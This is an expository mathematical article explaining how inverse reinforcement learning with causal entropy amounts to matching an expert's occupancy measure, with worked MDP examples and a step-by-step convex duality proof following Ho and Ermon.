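# Imitation Learning as Occupancy Measure Matching, and the Duality Behind It

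## Imitation from demonstrations and the ideas the argument needs

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it, rather than from a written statement of what counts as doing it well. One approach first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the records a cost that the expert seems to keep low, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to search for behaviour that keeps this cost low. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows that the resulting behaviour solves a constrained convex minimisation problem, and that the inferred cost is the set of Lagrange multipliers on that problem's constraints. Understanding this result requires some terms from sequential decision-making and convex duality.

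### Costs, policies and demonstrations

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent acting repeatedly in an uncertain world. It consists of sets of states s and actions a, dynamics P(s′|s,a) that give the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution p₀ over starting states, and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1, which makes later steps count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For their proof, Ho and Ermon assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the process runs forever.

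A driver crossing a city to get to work will do as an example. The state is the junction where the car stands, the actions are the roads leading out of it, and the dynamics cover luck with traffic and closures. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, so a driver who takes the ring road four mornings in five has a policy with 0.8 on that road at that junction. A cost c(s,a) charges a number for taking action a in state s: minutes, fuel, aggravation. The expected discounted cost of a policy is

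E_π[c] = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ]

where the states and actions come from following π. Much of the literature speaks of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

The goal of reinforcement learning is to find a policy that makes this sum small, which requires knowing the cost, and often nobody can write the cost down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of motorway driving. A driver has to balance keeping a safe following distance, staying off the kerb, avoiding pedestrians, maintaining speed and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights. In practice, they report, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, although demonstrating the task is easier.

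Behavioural cloning is the direct approach to learning from records of an expert policy, π_E. It uses supervised learning to pick the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely given the recorded states. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle in 1989 (Cevher, *Imitation Learning*, 2025). Cloning never runs the policy in the environment during training, and small errors can compound once the policy's own actions affect which states it visits.

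Inverse reinforcement learning imitates indirectly, by first inferring a cost function from the demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the task in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The usual reason for this extra step, which Abbeel and Ng give, is that reinforcement learning as a field presupposes that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. For example, a driver's route applies to one map, but the cost function inferred from it might carry over to another.

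### Why many costs fit the same behaviour

Many different costs can explain the same expert demonstrations. If the cost is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the expert's, so the zero cost fits any behaviour, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out. Doubling every cost also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Costs can also differ in states that the expert never visited, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that these differences may change which policy is optimal there without affecting the demonstrations. More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) credits Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about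 optimal behaviour.

One cost function can also make many behaviours optimal, and this second ambiguity matters more for imitation. Suppose the driver takes the ring road on 80% of mornings and the river road on 20%. A learner who assumes the driver is exactly optimal can explain the mixture only by assigning both roads exactly the same cost. But then a 50/50 split is also optimal, as is never taking the ring road, so optimising the inferred cost may produce behaviour very unlike the driver's.

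Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, deals with this by changing what it means to optimise. The causal entropy of a policy,

H(π) = E_π[ −log π(a|s) ],

is the expected discounted sum of the randomness of its action choices. The word "causal" is there because each choice conditions only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer explain what goes wrong otherwise: the entropy of whole trajectories also counts the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. With causal entropy in the objective, reinforcement learning becomes

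RL(c) = the policy π that minimises E_π[c] − H(π).

This is the soft-optimal policy for c. Each cost now has exactly one such policy, apart from the action probabilities in states the policy never reaches, which can be anything because they affect nothing.

Ziebart and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the future. In discounted form and with costs for rewards, their recursion reads

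Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = −log Σ_a exp(−Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp( V(s) − Q(s,a) ).

Q(s,a) is the cost, including the entropy term, of taking action a now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards. V(s) is a smoothed minimum of Q over the available actions. Replacing it with the true minimum gives value iteration, the textbook method for finding an ordinary optimal policy. If one action's Q is 1 higher than another's, that action is about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen. Transport researchers arrived at the same recursion in a different way, through the recursive logit models they use for route choice. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that the recursion underlies these models under stated assumptions.

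A small example from the 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues illustrates the smoothing. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One takes its own road from the first junction, while the other two share a road until a later fork. All costs are zero, and γ is set to 1 because the trip is short. At the later fork, V is −log 2 because two zero-cost options lie ahead. At the first junction, the shared road therefore has Q = −log 2 and the single road has Q = 0. This gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so each complete route has probability 1/3. A rival model, in which the driver weighs each road only by its best continuation, gives the single-road route 1/2 and each of the others 1/4, even though all three are equally good.

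The inverse problem then looks for the cost under which the expert does well compared with the best that any policy could do:

IRL(π_E) = the cost c that maximises min_π ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_π_E[c].

The score is high when c is low for the expert and high for other policies. Suppose the commute is a single choice between the ring road and the river road. If both roads have zero cost, the minimum is −log 2, the expert's average cost is 0, and the score is −0.693. If the river road's cost is raised to log 4, about 1.386, the minimum rises to −log(1 + 1/4) = −0.223, the expert's average cost is 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.277, and the score is −0.500. No cost function gives a higher score. The soft-optimal policy for this cost takes the ring road with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, the same probability as the expert.

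The zero cost now predicts an even split, so it no longer fits. But adding 5 to the cost of each road changes neither the score nor the policy. Although entropy gives each cost a single policy, many costs may still lead to the same policy.

### Prices on constraints

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord joining any two points on it, and strictly convex if the graph lies below the chord everywhere except at the endpoints. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser on a convex set. A convex problem is to minimise a convex function over a convex set, possibly subject to linear equations.

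Consider somebody who, left alone, would choose x = 5, and who suffers a loss of (x − 5)² for choosing anything else. A rule demands x = 3. There is nothing to work out: the constrained answer is 3 and the loss is 4. Now abolish the rule and put a price on breaking it. The person pays c for each unit above 3 and receives c for each unit below. The total is the Lagrangian,

L(x,c) = (x − 5)² + c(x − 3).

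At price c, the person picks x = 5 − c/2. Substituting this into the total gives the dual function g(c) = 2c − c²/4, which is the smallest total possible at that price.

| Price c | Choice of x | Dual value g(c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |

At a price of 4, the person chooses 3 even without the rule. *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions* (Iancu, 2025) solves the general version, finding the distance from a point to the solution set of a system of linear equations, and recovers the constrained optimum from the best price in the same way. The price also measures how fast the loss falls as the rule is relaxed. Relaxing the rule from 3 to 3.1 lowers the loss from 4 to 3.61, close to the drop of 0.4 implied by a price of 4 per unit.

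No entry in the last column can exceed 4, the constrained minimum. The penalty is zero for any x that satisfies the constraint, so the Lagrangian equals the original loss there, and minimising over all x can only give the same value or a lower one. Each multiplier therefore gives a lower bound on the constrained minimum. This is called weak duality, and as Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization*, it holds whether or not the problem is convex. The original problem is the primal, and the search for the multiplier with the highest bound is the dual. Strong duality holds when the highest bound equals the constrained minimum, as it does here.

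The pair x = 3, c = 4 is a saddle point of L, because no other x lowers L when c is fixed at 4, and no other c raises L when x is fixed at 3. Changing c has no effect at x = 3 because the constraint violation it multiplies is zero.

Convexity alone does not guarantee strong duality. Iancu gives the example of minimising e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, where y is at least 1. The constraint forces x = 0, so the minimum is 1. But for any nonnegative multiplier on x²/y, making x large and y much larger than x² brings both the penalty and the objective close to zero. The best lower bound from the dual is therefore 0, which leaves a gap of 1. Slater's condition excludes such cases by requiring a point in the interior (or relative interior) of the domain that satisfies all the constraints, and satisfies the nonlinear ones strictly.

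Even with strong duality, minimising the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier may not single out the solution to the constrained problem. Suppose we minimise −x for x between 0 and 5, again subject to x = 3. The optimal multiplier is 1, and the Lagrangian is then −3 for every x in the range, so x = 3 is only one of many minimisers. The driver with two equally good roads had the same problem. The squared loss avoided it by being strictly convex, and in imitation learning the entropy term provides the strict convexity.

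### The lineage, and the claim

Abbeel and Ng did not try to recover the true reward. They assumed that it was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or lane, and showed that a policy whose expected discounted feature totals match the expert's earns as much as the expert under every such reward. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the task as a game. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, formulated the task as a single linear program over discounted visit counts, which ran up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods in their experiments. Because many policies can match the same features, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) chose the matching distribution over paths with the greatest entropy, and fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Their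 2010 paper replaced path entropy with causal entropy to handle random dynamics properly, and derived the soft recursion from a Lagrangian in which the feature weights are the multipliers. Ho and Ermon then dropped the features and allowed any function of state and action as a cost.

That last step turns matching a few totals into matching everything the expert does. Write ρ_π(s,a) for the expected discounted number of times that policy π visits the pair (s,a), its occupancy measure, and ρ_E for the expert's. If the learner infers a cost without any restriction or penalty on its form, and some finite cost attains the maximum, then the soft-optimal policy for that cost is the policy of greatest causal entropy among those that visit every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert:

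RL(IRL(π_E)) = arg min_π { −H(π) : ρ_π = ρ_E }.

The recovered cost is the dual optimum of the problem on the right, and the induced policy, the one the two steps produce, is its primal optimum. In the commute example, only the 80/20 split satisfies the constraint, and its negative entropy of −0.500 equals the best score that any cost achieved. The cost of log 4 on the river road is the dual variable here, as the price of 4 was in the one-variable problem.

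Matching the expert's visits is the problem that the two steps were solving all along. Stating the problem this way does not by itself provide a policy, since a learner that knows the expert's visits exactly already knows what the expert does. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because it typically solves a reinforcement learning problem again each time it adjusts the cost function. Ho and Ermon ask why a learner that only needs to act should do this computation. An algorithm can instead try to match the visits directly, and can match them approximately when there are few demonstrations.

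The one-variable reasoning does not carry over directly. Gleave and Toyer observe that the entropy problem is not convex in general when the unknowns are the policy's action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a later state depends on the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead there. Ho and Ermon avoid this by treating the visits as the unknowns instead.

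## Occupancy measures: describing a policy by what it visits

The occupancy measure of a policy π, its expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, is

ρ_π(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each step visits exactly one state-action pair, so the table's entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Many authors multiply the table by 1−γ to make it a probability distribution, which changes nothing important.

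### A two-state example

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions, stay and switch. The process starts in A, and γ = 0.5. The expert switches with probability 0.75 when in A and stays with probability 0.75 when in B, so from either state the next state is B with probability 0.75.

The steps after the first carry weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1. The expected discounted number of visits to B is therefore 0.75. For A it is 1 for the starting step plus 0.25 for the rest, or 1.25. Splitting these totals by the expert's action probabilities gives ρ_E:

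| State | Stay | Switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3125 | 0.9375 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |

The four entries sum to 2, which is 1/(1−0.5).

*A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) describes a sampling procedure that gives the same numbers. The procedure draws a step t with probability (1−γ)γ^t, runs the policy up to that step, and records the state and action there. In the long run, each pair appears with frequency (1−γ)ρ(s,a), so about 47% of the draws here would be "switch in A".

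Half of those draws stop at the first step, and only about one in a thousand reaches step 10. Jarboui and Perchet object that occupancy matching therefore favours learners that copy the expert early on over learners that take longer to settle but end up with the right long-run behaviour. How much this matters depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, more than a third of the weight lies beyond step 100.

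### Expected cost is linear in the visits

Each time a policy takes action a in state s at step t, it pays γ^t c(s,a). Adding up these payments pair by pair, instead of step by step, gives

E_π[c] = Σ_s,a ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a).

If every switch costs 1 and staying costs 0, the expert's expected cost is 0.9375 + 0.1875 = 1.125. If every step spent in A costs 1, it is 1.25. Another policy with the same four numbers would have the same expected cost as the expert in both cases, and under every other additive cost, meaning any discounted sum of per-step costs that depend only on the state and action. If the expert cares about such a cost, a learner that matches ρ_E does exactly as well as the expert under it, without knowing what it is.

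Conversely, two policies with the same expected cost under every cost function must have the same occupancy measure, because a cost function that is 1 for a single state-action pair (s,a) and 0 for all others has expected value ρ(s,a). Syed and colleagues mention these indicator functions as an extreme case of their method, which assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted mixture of known functions. With one indicator function for every state-action pair, the learner starts with essentially no idea which policies are better than others, and the totals it has to compare make up the occupancy measure.

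### Which tables some policy can produce

Most tables of non-negative numbers do not come from any policy. No policy in the two-state world could visit B often without ever switching in A, for example. The exact condition comes from counting arrivals. A visit to state s either happens at the start, with probability p₀(s), or follows directly on a visit to some pair (s′,a′), which leads to s with probability P(s|s′,a′). In the second case the visit to s comes one step later than the visit that led to it, so it counts γ times as much. Therefore, for every state s,

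Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′).

These are the flow constraints. They work like traffic at a junction, where the cars leaving must equal the cars arriving, except that a fraction 1−γ of the traffic vanishes on every road. In the example, the constraint for A is 0.3125 + 0.9375 = 1 + 0.5 × (0.3125 + 0.1875), because the agent can arrive in A by starting there, staying there or switching out of B. For B, it is 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.5 × (0.9375 + 0.5625).

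Four unknowns and two equations leave a flat two-dimensional region, and requiring the entries to be non-negative cuts it down to a triangle. Its corners are the occupancy measures of policies that never randomise:

| Policy | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch in A, stay in B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always switch | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

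The expert's table lies inside the triangle. It is the weighted average of the three rows with weights 5/32, 18/32 and 9/32.

With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. It is convex because its constraints are linear, and bounded because the entries always sum to 1/(1−γ). Finding the policy with the lowest expected cost means solving a linear programme over this polytope. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this programme, in which the value function is the multiplier on the flow constraints.

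The triangle also shows why this expert, like the driver who mixes two roads, needs the entropy term. A linear function on a triangle has its minimum at an interior point only if it is constant, so without that term, any cost that makes the expert exactly optimal makes every other policy optimal too.

### From visits back to a policy

Counting arrivals shows that every policy's occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints. It remains to show that every table satisfying them belongs to a policy. Take any such ρ, write d(s) = Σ_a′ ρ(s,a′) for the total number of visits to s, and set

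π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / d(s)

wherever d(s) is positive. In the remaining states, choose any action probabilities at all. The claim is that ρ is the occupancy measure of this π.

By construction ρ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) in every state, since both sides are zero where d(s) is zero. Putting this into the flow constraints gives

d(s) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_s′ P_π(s|s′) d(s′),

where P_π(s|s′) is the probability that someone following π moves from s′ to s. The true visit totals of π, call them d_π, satisfy the same equations. Subtracting one set from the other, the difference e = d − d_π satisfies e(s) = γ Σ_s′ P_π(s|s′) e(s′). Now take absolute values and add over all states. The probabilities of leaving s′ for the various next states sum to 1, so

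Σ_s |e(s)| ≤ γ Σ_s′ |e(s′)|.

The two sums are the same number. Since γ is less than 1, that number must be zero, so d = d_π. Multiplying both by π(a|s) gives ρ = ρ_π. Syed and colleagues prove the same thing by writing the equations in matrix form and showing that the matrix is invertible, which again depends on γ being less than 1.

Conversely, if ρ is the occupancy measure of a policy π, then ρ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s), and dividing by d(s) recovers π in every state it visits. In states π never visits, the ratio is 0/0 and therefore undefined. Ho and Ermon state that this ratio gives the only policy with occupancy measure ρ, but that is strictly true only if π visits every state.

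The list of corners contains an example. Two possible actions in each of two states make four policies that never randomise, but the triangle has only three corners. A policy that always stays in A produces the first row whether it would stay or switch in B, because it never reaches B. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give every action the same probability in unvisited states and remark that this choice is arbitrary. The choice does no harm as long as the environment stays the same, since a learner that matches the expert's visits never reaches those states either. If something pushed the learner into B, though, the expert's occupancy measure would not indicate what to do there.

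### Experts with a memory

A policy, as defined so far, depends only on the current state, but a human expert's actions may also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a driver may take the river road today because the ring road was dull yesterday.

This doesn't matter for ρ. The arrival count assumed that the dynamics are Markov, but assumed nothing about how the expert picks actions. So the occupancy measure of an expert with a memory also satisfies the flow constraints, and by the result just proved, the ratio ρ(s,a)/d(s) defines a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. In effect, the ratio averages what the expert does in s over all its visits to s. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) extends the result to general state spaces and credits the proof to Borkar in 1988.

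The memoryless replacement can behave quite differently from the original policy. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) uses a world with one state and two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the episode. With γ = 0.5, a policy that loops exactly twice and then stops has a discounted visit count of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and the stopping action accounts for 0.25 of it. The replacement therefore stops with probability 0.25/1.75 = 1/7 at every step. Its discounted counts match the original's exactly, but it takes a random number of steps that averages seven, while the original always takes three. With γ = 0.9, the stopping probability would be about 0.30, so the replacement depends on the discount factor even though the original behaviour does not.

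Similarly, suppose a second expert in the two-state world picks one of the three corner policies at random before starting, with probabilities 5/32, 18/32 and 9/32, and then follows it forever. This expert needs just enough memory to remember the pick. Its occupancy measure is the weighted average of the three corners, which is ρ_E. As long as the environment stays the same throughout, a single memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as such a mixture. Syed and colleagues used this to simplify earlier apprenticeship methods, which returned a random mixture of policies.

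The conversion loses the distribution over whole trajectories. The second expert remains in A forever with probability 5/32, while the first is certain to leave eventually. If each switch costs 1, both have an average total cost of 1.125, but the variance of the total is 0.19 for the first expert and 0.42 for the second. This difference matters to anyone who cares about risk, and the two experts also differ under a one-off cost that applies if the process ever enters B. Neither concern is an additive cost on the current state and action, so matching ρ gives no guarantee about it. The one-off cost does become additive if the state also records whether the process has already been in B, but the table to match is then larger.

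### Averaging policies is not averaging visits

So far the change of variables looks like a relabelling. Its real use is that it changes which optimisation problems are convex.

Suppose the only thing that costs anything in the two-state world is switching out of B, at a charge of 1. Compare two policies:

- Switch in A, stay in B. This policy reaches B and never leaves, so its cost is 0.
- Stay in A, switch in B. This policy never reaches B, so its cost is also 0.

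Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that chooses evenly between stay and switch in both states. This policy can reach B and then leave it, so its expected cost is 0.25. That exceeds 0, the average of the two original costs, so expected cost is not convex in the policy. The averaged policy can take the first policy's action that leads to B and then the second policy's action that incurs the charge there, which neither original policy does. Subtracting causal entropy does not make the objective convex. If the charge is 6 instead of 1, the objective is still 0 for both original policies but 1.5 − 1.386 = 0.114 for the averaged one.

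Averaging the two occupancy measures gives a different result. The midpoint of (0, 1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0), in the column order of the list of corners, is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The matching policy switches in A with probability 1/3 and always stays in B, and its cost is 0, as the linear formula requires. In each state, this policy averages the original policies' action probabilities, weighted by how often each one visits that state. The second policy's choice to switch in B gets no weight because that policy never visits B.

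Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that expected reward can fail to be concave in the policy, which is equivalent to expected cost failing to be convex. This remains true when the policy is described by softmax parameters instead of probabilities. Searching over policies can still work well in ordinary reinforcement learning. They also show that if the search starts from a distribution that gives weight to every state an optimal policy visits, then a policy is optimal whenever no small change to its action probabilities can improve it. This result is not enough for the duality argument, because the standard conditions for strong duality assume a convex problem. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) handles constraints on expected costs in the same way, by rewriting a non-convex problem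 over policies as a linear programme over occupancy measures.

### Causal entropy as a function of visits

Expected cost is linear in ρ, and the feasible set is convex. The entropy term is the only part of the objective left to check. Since π(a|s) = ρ(s,a)/d(s), the causal entropy of a policy is

H(ρ) = −Σ_s,a ρ(s,a) log( ρ(s,a)/d(s) ).

H(ρ) differs from −Σ ρ log ρ, the entropy of the table itself, which would also reward spreading visits over many states. The table's entropy is easily seen to be strictly concave, because it is a sum of strictly concave functions of one entry each. The concavity of H(ρ) is harder to see because each logarithm also involves the state's total. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, remark that the convexity of −H(ρ) is "not immediately obvious", although earlier work had covered the easier case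 in which the state includes the time step.

Ho and Ermon's proof uses the log-sum inequality. For positive numbers x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂,

(x₁ + x₂) log( (x₁ + x₂)/(y₁ + y₂) ) ≤ x₁ log(x₁/y₁) + x₂ log(x₂/y₂),

with equality only if x₁/y₁ = x₂/y₂. This follows from the strict convexity of t log t, applied to a weighted average of the two ratios. With the usual convention that 0 log 0 is 0, it extends to entries that are zero.

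Now take two feasible tables ρ and ρ′, with state totals d and d′, and a number λ strictly between 0 and 1. For each pair (s,a), substitute

x₁ = λρ(s,a), x₂ = (1−λ)ρ′(s,a), y₁ = λd(s), y₂ = (1−λ)d′(s).

On the right-hand side λ and 1−λ cancel inside the logarithms. Adding over all pairs and reversing the sign gives

H(λρ + (1−λ)ρ′) ≥ λH(ρ) + (1−λ)H(ρ′),

so H is concave. Equality requires the ratios ρ(s,a)/d(s) and ρ′(s,a)/d′(s) to agree for every action in every state that both tables visit.

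Strict concavity requires that equality hold only when ρ and ρ′ are the same table. Ho and Ermon go directly from equal ratios to equal policies, which skips states that have visits in only one table. We can cover those states with a single policy that uses the ratios from ρ wherever ρ has visits and the ratios from ρ′ wherever ρ′ has visits. This is consistent because the ratios agree where both have visits. The new policy matches the policy of ρ in every state that the policy of ρ reaches, so its occupancy measure is ρ. By the same reasoning, its occupancy measure is also ρ′. A policy has only one occupancy measure, so ρ = ρ′.

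The first two corners of the triangle illustrate the inequality. Neither policy randomises, so both have zero entropy. Their midpoint, which switches in A with probability 1/3, has entropy 0.955.

This last step needs the flow constraints, because H is not strictly concave on the whole orthant of non-negative tables. Multiplying every entry of ρ_E by a positive constant leaves the ratios unchanged and multiplies the entropy by the same constant, so doubling the entries raises the entropy from 1.1247 to 2.2493. H is therefore linear between ρ_E and 2ρ_E, which a strictly concave function cannot be. The flow constraints exclude 2ρ_E because its entries sum to 4 and the constraints require a sum of 2. Doubling only the two entries for B also preserves the ratios, but it violates the constraints because B would then have 1.5 visits, while arrivals would account for only 0.5 × (0.9375 + 1.125)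 ≈ 1.03.

Neu and colleagues prove convexity of the negative entropy by another route, in a setting that averages rewards over time, and note that their theory extends to discounted occupancy measures. They compute how far −H(ρ) lies above its tangent at another table ρ′ and obtain

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/π′(a|s) ).

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in state s, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is never negative, so −H never falls below its tangents and is therefore convex. The whole expression is also convex in ρ, but *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that it is not in general convex in the policy π. The choice of variables therefore matters here, as it did for expected cost.

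Nothing in this depends on the logarithm in particular. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the negative entropy of the action probabilities with any convex function Ω of them, and consider

f(ρ) = Σ_s d(s) Ω( π(·|s) ).

In each state, the policy for a mixture of two tables is a weighted average of the two policies, with weights proportional to λd(s) and (1−λ)d′(s). Applying the convexity of Ω to this average in each state shows that f is convex, and strictly convex if Ω is. One example uses sparse Tsallis entropy, a measure of randomness that allows an optimal policy to give some actions probability zero, which the soft-optimal policy never does in a state it visits.

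Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present the strict version as a correction to Jeon and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that a strictly convex Ω does not always produce a strictly convex function of ρ. That doubt is justified for arbitrary non-negative tables, which the written proof of the strict version compares, because doubling ρ doubles f whatever Ω is. Strict convexity does hold on the set defined by the flow constraints, because two different tables in that set always differ in their action probabilities in some state that both visit.

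## The duality argument, step by step

In their general theorem, Ho and Ermon charge the learner a penalty ψ(c) for choosing the cost c. The simplest case makes this penalty constant and allows every function of state and action as a cost. Let c* be any cost that inverse reinforcement learning recovers from the expert policy in this case, and let π* be the induced policy, which entropy-regularised reinforcement learning finds for c*. Their Corollary 3.2.1 states that

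ρ_π* = ρ_E.

The induced policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does.

The proof takes the table of visits as the unknown and relies on three facts: a table satisfies the flow constraints exactly when some policy produces it, expected cost is linear in the table, and causal entropy is strictly concave in it. D denotes the set of tables that satisfy the flow constraints.

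### The matching problem and its prices

The primal problem is to

minimise −H(ρ) over ρ in D, subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every s and a.

Each equality gets a price c(s,a). A learner that visits the pair (s,a) more often than the expert pays c(s,a) for every extra visit, and a learner that visits it less often gets the same amount back for every missing visit. Adding these payments to the objective gives the Lagrangian,

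L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) + Σ_s,a c(s,a) ( ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ).

The multipliers can be negative, because a learner's occupancy can be above or below the expert's. The flow constraints have no multipliers yet. They are part of the definition of D, and every learner satisfies them because they only describe the environment's dynamics.

The two-state world has four equalities, so it has four Lagrange multipliers. D is a triangle there, so two well-chosen equalities determine the expert's table and the other two are redundant. This is one reason different sets of multipliers can lead to the same behaviour.

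The multipliers c fully enforce the equalities if they are chosen after ρ. If ρ differs from ρ_E, some pair has more visits under ρ than under ρ_E, because all tables in D have the same total. Raising that pair's multiplier makes L arbitrarily large. The maximum of L over c is therefore finite only at ρ = ρ_E, where it equals −H(ρ_E), so the minimum over ρ of this maximum is the value of the primal problem.

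The dual problem reverses the order of the two choices. We first fix the multipliers, and the learner then picks the occupancy measure that minimizes the Lagrangian. We choose the multipliers to make that minimum as large as possible.

### Why the dual is inverse reinforcement learning

At prices c, the learner's cheapest response has the value

g(c) = min over ρ in D of L(ρ,c).

Now replace each table with a policy that produces it. The sum of c(s,a)ρ(s,a) becomes E_π[c], and H(ρ) becomes H(π). The terms containing ρ_E add up to the expert's expected cost, which does not depend on the learner, so

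g(c) = min_π ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_π_E[c].

This is exactly the objective that inverse reinforcement learning maximises, so the recovered cost c* is by definition a dual optimum. The cost of each state-action pair is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that the learner visits that pair as often as the expert does.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves a related duality for a learner that only has to match the expert's expected feature totals. The problem has one multiplier per feature, and the multipliers are the weights of a linear reward. With one indicator feature for every state-action pair, the problem becomes the matching problem above, apart from signs.

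Zeng and colleagues find the learner's best response by differentiating with respect to the action probabilities, as Gleave and Toyer do for finite-horizon tasks. Both derivations give the soft recursion. But the problem is not convex in those probabilities, so a zero derivative alone does not prove that the policy is the best response. For that step, Zeng and colleagues rely on earlier work on entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

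With tables as the unknowns, the recursion follows from a second round of pricing. The minimisation inside g has constraints of its own, namely the flow constraints. Let V(s) be the price on the flow constraint of state s, let d(s) again be the total number of visits to s, and let Q(s,a) be c(s,a) plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Adding the priced flow constraints to E_π[c] − H(π) and collecting terms gives

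Σ_s p₀(s) V(s) + Σ_s d(s) [ Σ_a π(a|s) ( Q(s,a) + log π(a|s) ) − V(s) ].

In each state, the sum over actions is smallest when π(a|s) is proportional to exp(−Q(s,a)), and its minimum is then −log Σ_a exp(−Q(s,a)). If V(s) were larger than this minimum, the bracket would be negative and increasing d(s) would lower the total without limit, so V(s) can be at most the minimum. The optimal Lagrange multipliers make V(s) equal to the minimum in every state, which is the soft recursion. The brackets are then zero, leaving Σ_s p₀(s)V(s), the average soft value of the starting state. Neu and colleagues derive the counterpart for average rewards, where the multipliers V are unique up to an added constant. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has two sets of multipliers, V for the flow constraints and c for the match with the expert.

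### From the recovered cost to the expert's visits

The proof of the corollary now takes five steps.

1. The recovered cost c* maximises g. This uses the change of variables from policies to tables, which showed that g is the score of inverse reinforcement learning.
2. The table ρ_π* minimises L(ρ,c*) over D. Reinforcement learning minimises E_π[c*] − H(π), which differs from L only by the expert's expected cost, a constant.
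3. The expert's table ρ_E also minimises L(ρ,c*) over D. By strong duality, the minimum g(c*) equals the value of the primal problem, −H(ρ_E). At ρ_E every mismatch is zero, so L(ρ_E,c*) is −H(ρ_E) too.
4. L(ρ,c*) has only one minimiser over D, because −H is strictly convex there and the price term is linear. The tables in steps 2 and 3 are therefore the same, so ρ_π* = ρ_E.
5. Dividing each entry by its state's total gives π* = π_E in every state that the expert visits. This uses the formula that turns visits back into a policy.

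If strong duality failed, g(c*) would be lower than −H(ρ_E). Some other table would then have a lower objective value than the expert's under the costs c*, and reinforcement learning would return that table instead. If strong duality held but strict convexity did not, the expert's table would still be a minimiser, but others might tie with it, as in the earlier example of minimising −x subject to x = 3.

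The convexity of D and −H does not guarantee strong duality in general, though Ho and Ermon infer strong duality from it. A NIPS 2016 reviewer called their proof "quite sloppy" and asked for Slater's condition, which the published proof does not mention. If the expert takes every action with positive probability, however, we can prove strong duality directly with one explicit cost function.

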